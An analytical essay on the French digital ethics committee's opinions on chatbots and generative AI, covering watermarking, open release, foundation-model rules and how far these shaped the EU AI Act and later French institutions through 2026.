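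In October OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT text in the EU. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's results for 200-token passages. With a target of 1% false alarms, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked passages, but only 17% after someone had changed a quarter of the words.

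These figures are a problem for the committee's plan to give teachers checking software modelled on anti-plagiarism tools. At that error rate, the software would flag about ten of every thousand honest essays and miss most of the machine-written ones that students had edited. The mutual imitation that the committee expected in 2021 would also make its 2023 remedy less reliable, and *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* advises taking this imitation into account whenever judging a text's origin.

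### Open release and high-risk models

Open release means publishing a model so that others can download, study and adapt it. CNPEN was convinced that language models benefit greatly from this, because outside researchers find flaws sooner and more companies can compete. OpenAI and Google kept some models closed, and OpenAI cited the risk of misuse. The committee gave the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI first released in a reduced version in 2019. About six months later, an openly available competitor matched the full model, so withholding it had gained OpenAI only a little time.

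The committee compared this dilemma with "dual use research of concern" in biology, meaning useful research that others could turn to serious harm. It cited *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), in which Adomaitis and Grinbaum redefined the biological categories to fit language models. According to the paper, Adomaitis conceived the sections that introduce the framework and apply it to AI, and Grinbaum edited them.

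G6 makes open release depend on the designers' awareness of the risks and on explicit criteria for transparency and evaluation. Awareness is a weak condition because nobody can verify it, and a company cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. The criteria could be a stronger condition, but the committee did not specify them. C8 is more concrete because it asks designers to study unexpected behaviour before release and publish the results of adversarial tests.

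In recommendation G7, the committee asked that the AI Act treat generative AI systems and foundation models on the market as high-risk, the strictest category short of a ban. One reason is that a flaw in a foundation model can pass into every application built on it, where other companies may be unable to fix it. But the committee also held that a machine's lack of understanding may not matter in a poem and can be disastrous in a critical decision, which is an argument for regulating particular uses. The press release was more cautious, saying only that the committee "tends" to regard these systems as high-risk.

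G7 exempts models published under a non-commercial licence from the high-risk rules, although their designers would still have duties of transparency and evaluation. The exemption protects open research but is hard to justify by risk alone because the licence does not change what a model can do. G8 assigns legal responsibility to the providers of foundation models and to the companies that deploy applications based on them. Moral responsibility extends to designers and developers.

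### How far makers should control their models

After the initial training, makers filter a model's output and train it further on the answers that human annotators prefer. The committee distrusted this process because annotators follow the maker's instructions, often for low pay, and may not share the users' culture, and because nobody outside the company checks the result. It also thought that some filters resembled censorship. In C2, it asked makers to keep restrictions proportionate to proven risks and not to alter generated language more than necessary, particularly for regulatory or ideological reasons.

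C7 is in tension with this, because it requires control and filtering to reduce the projection of human traits. Suppose a chatbot tells a bereaved user, "I'm sorry, I know how you feel." A filter could remove the claim to know the feeling, the condolence or even the word "I". The committee gave no measure of how much filtering is necessary, and its theory makes this hard to determine. If any use of language causes projection, filtering can never eliminate it, and a maker can always justify another filter. Evidence of harm from attachment was also limited, so it is unclear whether C7 meets the standard of proven risk in C2.

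The two recommendations are compatible if C7 applies only to false suggestions that a machine has feelings or experiences, and C2 protects the subjects it may discuss and the opinions it may express. The committee did not make this distinction. The control agency it proposed in G3 could settle disputed cases.

Watermarking raises a similar difficulty, since it affects word choice to satisfy a regulation. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects to Claude's watermark because it interferes with word choice. Anthropic replies that the method never forces a word the model would not otherwise have considered. It also cites a Google DeepMind test in which users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers did not differ significantly. On this evidence, such a watermark is compatible with C2. A green-list watermark with a large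 bonus is harder to defend because it changes the odds of each word more.

### Judgements that progress has overtaken

The committee called artificial general intelligence, which would equal or surpass human intelligence, an "unreachable" horizon, and none of its 22 recommendations prepares for it. It accused the makers of ChatGPT of using the idea to feed hopes and fears, avoid concrete problems and gain influence over regulation. That criticism may be fair whether or not general AI is possible. But the committee gave no technical argument for calling general AI unreachable, and progress since 2023 counts strongly against that judgement. By April 2025 Grinbaum was showing an audience models that reason step by step, agents that carry out tasks, and systems for automated scientific research.

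The committee also doubted that models larger than those of 2023 would perform better. It cited Google's PaLM 2, which had fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) than the 540 billion of its predecessor, PaLM. This example shows that makers can improve a model without enlarging it, but not that enlarging models had stopped bringing gains. The opinion's section on emergent behaviour suggests otherwise, stating that some abilities appear only in very large models. Models have since become far more capable, partly through scale and partly through step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools. The committee's more limited suggestion that smaller models might do well on specialised tasks is compatible with these developments.

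CNPEN observed in the opinion that a foundation model by itself gives no references to sources. This matters less in practice now, because research agents can search for documents and cite them, but users still have to check that a cited document supports the answer.

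## What became of the recommendations, and the permanent committee, 2021 to 2026

The pilot committee wanted its opinions to shape European rules as well as French ones. When the chatbot opinion came out in 2021, Kirchner said he wanted to "create a standard" and cited Europe's leading role in data protection as an example, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Le comité d’éthique préconise un cadre pour les chatbots santé*. The AI Act now requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines and generated text to carry a mark, as the committee had recommended. This similarity does not by itself show that the committee influenced the Act, because many other people wanted the same things.

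### Routes from an opinion to a decision

The most direct route for the recommendations was through the minister who had requested the opinion. Officials also met committee members during drafting, as at the 2023 hearings, but the list of people heard does not show what those officials later did with the committee's ideas.

Members could also take ideas to other bodies they belonged to. CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024* mentions UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the European Commission's expert group on AI. Kirchner writes there that the 2023 opinion was central to the National Academy of Medicine's thinking for its report on generative AI in health. This is the clearest example of another French institution using the opinion, although the claim comes from the committee's own director. The CNRS ethics committee endorsed the chatbot opinion's recommendations in 2024.

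Delfraissy, the president of the CCNE, admits in the activity report that the impact of an advisory body is hard to measure. He thinks the CCNE's opinions matter most when they feed a national debate and inform members of parliament writing a law. His examples include the opinion on assisted reproduction for single women and female couples. The CCNE has an advantage because since 2011 it has had to organise public debates before each revision of the bioethics law. The pilot committee had no such law to prepare for and depended on legislative timetables set by others.

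Two parliamentary reports covered much of the same ground as the 2023 opinion. In one of them, *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, Pradal and Rambaud (2024) discussed content marking as a way to control systems in advance. They considered the data protection authority, the CNIL, best placed to regulate generative AI, whereas the CNPEN had proposed a control agency. They found that public administrations other than the CNIL showed little enthusiasm for their inquiry and had barely begun to think about the effects of generative AI. This suggests the opinion had not yet had much effect in the ministries.

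The other report, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), came from the parliamentary office for science and technology. It covered bias, false answers and the dominance of English, all of which the committee had also raised. But it described artificial general intelligence as possible but not certain, while the committee had called it unreachable. These subjects were common in public debate by 2024, so the overlap is weak evidence that either report drew on the committee's opinion.

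The AI Act is a better test, because its successive versions can be set beside the opinions.

| Date | AI Act | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | |
| September 2021 | | The plenary adopts the chatbot opinion |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes its position | |
| 30 June 2023 | | The plenary adopts the generative AI opinion |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text | |
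| May 2024 | The member states give final approval | A decree creates the permanent committee |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin | |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties begin | |

### Telling users that they face a machine

The committee recommended in September 2021 that chatbots identify themselves as machines. The European Commission had included this duty in its AI Act proposal five months earlier, which the committee mentioned in its opinion. In April 2019, eight months before the committee first met, the Commission's expert group on AI had written that people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. Raja Chatila belonged to that group, so the committee may well have taken the idea from the EU.

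The member states kept the disclosure rule in their common position of December 2022, so France did not need to defend it. In the final Act it is part of Article 50, which requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The information must be clear and reach the user by the first interaction at the latest. The committee had asked only that the timing suit the case.

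The committee's distinctive claim, that a notice is not enough, had less success. The Act bans some forms of harmful manipulation, a ban that also dates back to the 2021 proposal. The committee's Recommendation 1 was to limit how human a chatbot seems, but the Act contains no general duty to do so.

### Marking generated text

The timing makes it possible that the committee influenced the Act's requirement to mark generated text. The 2021 proposal required people who made deepfakes (realistic false images, sound or video) to disclose them, but it did not require a mark in ordinary generated text. Negotiators added that requirement during the final talks, after the committee had published its 2023 opinion and called for compulsory watermarks.

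Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form. The Act's wording matches the committee's on robustness, interoperability and technical feasibility.

This may suggest the committee's influence, but the words are ordinary engineering terms. The G7 countries also recommended watermarks and similar techniques "where technically feasible" in their October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. Showing that the committee influenced the wording would require a negotiating document or a participant's account that mentions its opinion.

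Grinbaum and his co-rapporteurs wanted a mark that a reader could find with little effort, but the Act requires only that a machine can detect it. The Act also exempts tools that merely help with standard editing, such as spelling correctors.

Another part of Article 50 is closer to the committee's reasoning. Anyone who publishes generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The committee's main concern was also whether a text had a responsible author. But the exception could hide the origin of many articles from readers.

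French legislation focused on images and voices. A May 2024 law made it an offence to publish AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or stated. The law did not require watermarks in text.

In early 2026, DWF's *Newsletter Tech / Data* (2026) still listed a proposal to simplify and adjust parts of the Act as under discussion. The amended rules gave older systems extra time to comply with the marking duty. That time has run out, so the duty now covers both old and new systems, three and a half years after the committee asked for it.

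### Foundation models

The committee's advice to treat foundation models as high-risk found little support in the French government. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that makers of these models should follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself, and worried about holding back European companies. Barrot, the minister who had asked for the committee's opinion, was still in charge of digital affairs, so he had the advice well before his government took a nearly opposite position.

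Neither side got what it wanted. Sabatou and colleagues describe the final Act as two sets of rules placed side by side: the original one regulates uses according to their risk, and the later one regulates the models. The second set requires makers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for most of what the committee called foundation models, to do the following:

- prepare technical documentation
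- inform the companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy on copyright
- publish a summary of the training data

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Makers of such models must carry out adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An application built on a model counts as high-risk only if it is used for a high-risk purpose, such as selecting job applicants.

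This arrangement addresses part of the committee's argument, because the duty to inform other companies gives them a better chance of noticing a flaw inherited from the model. The compulsory tests also resemble recommendation C8, although the committee wanted makers to publish the results, which the Act does not generally require.

The Act's exemption for open models is more carefully designed than the committee's, which depended only on a non-commercial licence. The Act exempts makers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

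The committee probably had little influence on these rules. Parliament had voted for specific duties on foundation models two weeks before the plenary adopted the opinion, so the negotiators already had a proposal for binding rules. The CCNE's activity report later repeated the softer wording of the 2023 press release instead of the recommendation the plenary had adopted.

### Deadbots and the research centre

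France does not seem to have passed a specific law on deadbots since the 2021 opinion. In *Éthique et intelligence artificielle*, a March lecture, Tessier (2026) still presented consent, dignity and the effect on mourning as open questions. She also described a newer practice, in which a system writes "advance directives" for someone who has already died. Such directives normally record a patient's wishes about treatment at the end of life, so inventing them could be more serious than inventing a conversation.

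France also does not appear to have created the sovereign centre for research and training on "AI, Science and Society" that the committee proposed in 2023. In early 2025 the government launched INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which coordinates the work of existing public bodies on testing and safety. Its role is narrower than that of the proposed centre, which would also have covered teaching and the effects of AI on society.

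### From pilot to permanent committee

The government did act on the committee's own future, but slowly. Kirchner recalls in the activity report that the pilot committee was meant to finish in 18 months but worked for four and a half years, partly because of the pandemic. Its members were volunteers, and it had no full-time drafter until September 2022. It produced nine opinions.

The decree of 23 May 2024 created the CCNEN, the permanent committee. In slides from October 2025, *Libertés de penser et de s’exprimer*, Kirchner quotes the decree's first article, which places the committee under the Prime Minister but states that it works in full independence. The article tasks the CCNEN with advising public authorities, organising public debate and taking part in international discussions. Although the committee is called permanent, the decree created it for only five years.

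The committee has twenty members and a president. According to CCNE du Numérique's press release on the decree, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), the President of the Republic, ministers, universities and certain foundations can refer questions to it, and it can also choose its own subjects. More people and institutions can therefore refer questions to it than actually did so to the pilot.

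At the end of 2024 the committee had neither a president nor members. Delfraissy wrote that its creation was very late and had become urgent. President Emmanuel Macron appointed Kirchner to lead it in February 2025. His term is three years, renewable once, according to CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025). The members followed in September, more than 15 months after the decree. France therefore had no complete digital ethics committee while experts overseen by the European Commission wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The code concerned how to apply rules on which the pilot had tried to advise.

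### Grinbaum's appointment

Grinbaum joined the CCNEN under a decree that Prime Minister François Bayrou signed on 4 September 2025. The *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (Journal officiel, 2025) lists the person or institution that proposed each member. Ministers proposed seven of the members. The minister for digital affairs, then Clara Chappaz, proposed Grinbaum, the education minister proposed Chatila, and the research minister proposed Tessier.

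Six of the twenty members had served on the pilot: Grinbaum, Chatila, Tessier, Éric Germain, Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski. They and Kirchner, the president, brought much of the pilot's experience to the new committee. Devillers, Grinbaum's co-rapporteur on both opinions, is not a member.

The appointment is evidence that the digital ministry valued Grinbaum's expertise, but not that it agreed with the 2023 opinion, which Chappaz had not commissioned and the government had partly opposed. Members are unpaid and independent of whoever proposed them, according to CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). The selection method still gives ministers a considerable say in who advises them.

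### The committee's work in 2026

The CCNEN's first opinion, *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), is numbered 10, continuing the pilot committee's series. It is a joint opinion with the CCNE on technologies that measure or change brain activity. These include brain-machine interfaces, which turn brain signals into a machine's response and can, for example, let a paralysed person move a cursor. The CCNEN adopted the opinion on 12 February 2026, the CCNE adopted it a week later, and they published it on 7 April.

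Grinbaum was one of 19 people in the working group. The co-rapporteurs were Tessier and Jean-Antoine Girault, a neurologist from the CCNE. Like the texts of 2020, the opinion does not identify Grinbaum's contribution. The group began work under the pilot committee and heard 19 people, including research colleagues of surgeons and neurologists, company representatives and two people from the patients' association France Parkinson. They were a broader set of witnesses than the seven heard by the generative AI group in 2023.

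The two committees took firmer positions than the pilot had on deadbots or open models. They recommended banning implanted devices outside medicine, and banning all these technologies for children outside medicine and research. They also wanted to forbid companies from using brain data to target advertising or feed recommendation algorithms. They proposed treating the use of such data in hiring or dismissal as discrimination, and named the articles of the criminal code that parliament should change.

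This opinion also has a clearer route into law. The committees asked for neurotechnology to be included in the public debates that the CCNE organises before the next bioethics law. By working with the CCNE, the digital committee gained access to a legislative process, which it had lacked for its 2021 and 2023 opinions.

On 23 February 2026, CCNE and CCNEN also issued a joint declaration, *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques*. It mainly concerns social networks but extends its criticism of addictive design to generative AI and "AI companions", chatbots that people use for company. The committees asked for default settings that protect young people, and held designers solely responsible for these settings, rather than users or parents. The pilot committee was less strict in 2021, accepting that users could share responsibility if they misused a chatbot. The difference may reflect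 the age of the users concerned. The declaration names no individual authors, so Grinbaum's part in it is unknown.

### Companion chatbots

Grinbaum had addressed the same subject a month earlier. The programme for a conference on 19 January 2026, Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *IA compagnons* (2026), lists him as giving a half-hour keynote on ethical questions in designing companions based on language models. The topic followed naturally from his work on the 2021 opinion, because the committee had seen attachment to chatbots as a risk, and attachment is the purpose of a companion.

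It is unclear whether the conference was a CCNEN event. It took place at the university, and the programme lists no organiser. Zolynski, who co-directs the university's AI observatory, gave one of the opening addresses, Villata gave the first keynote and Kirchner chaired the afternoon. The programme introduces Grinbaum as head of the CEA's digital ethics committee and mentions his CCNEN seat only in his biography, so his talk is better read as his own work than as the committee's position. The talk did reach people with power over the subject, because the afternoon panel included staff from the CNIL and from Arcom and Arcep, the media and telecoms regulators.

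On 10 November 2026, a commission on generative AI and vulnerability gave President Macron its report, according to Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). Its members included Villata and Zolynski, who had both served on the pilot committee. In the version published by the Élysée, the commission warns that generative AI is eroding the boundary between humans and machines, and it describes emotional attachment to a chatbot as a one-sided projection. The pilot committee had used the same idea of projection in 2021 and 2023. Villata and Zolynski may have brought it to the commission, but by 2026 it was also common among researchers and regulators who had never worked with the pilot committee.
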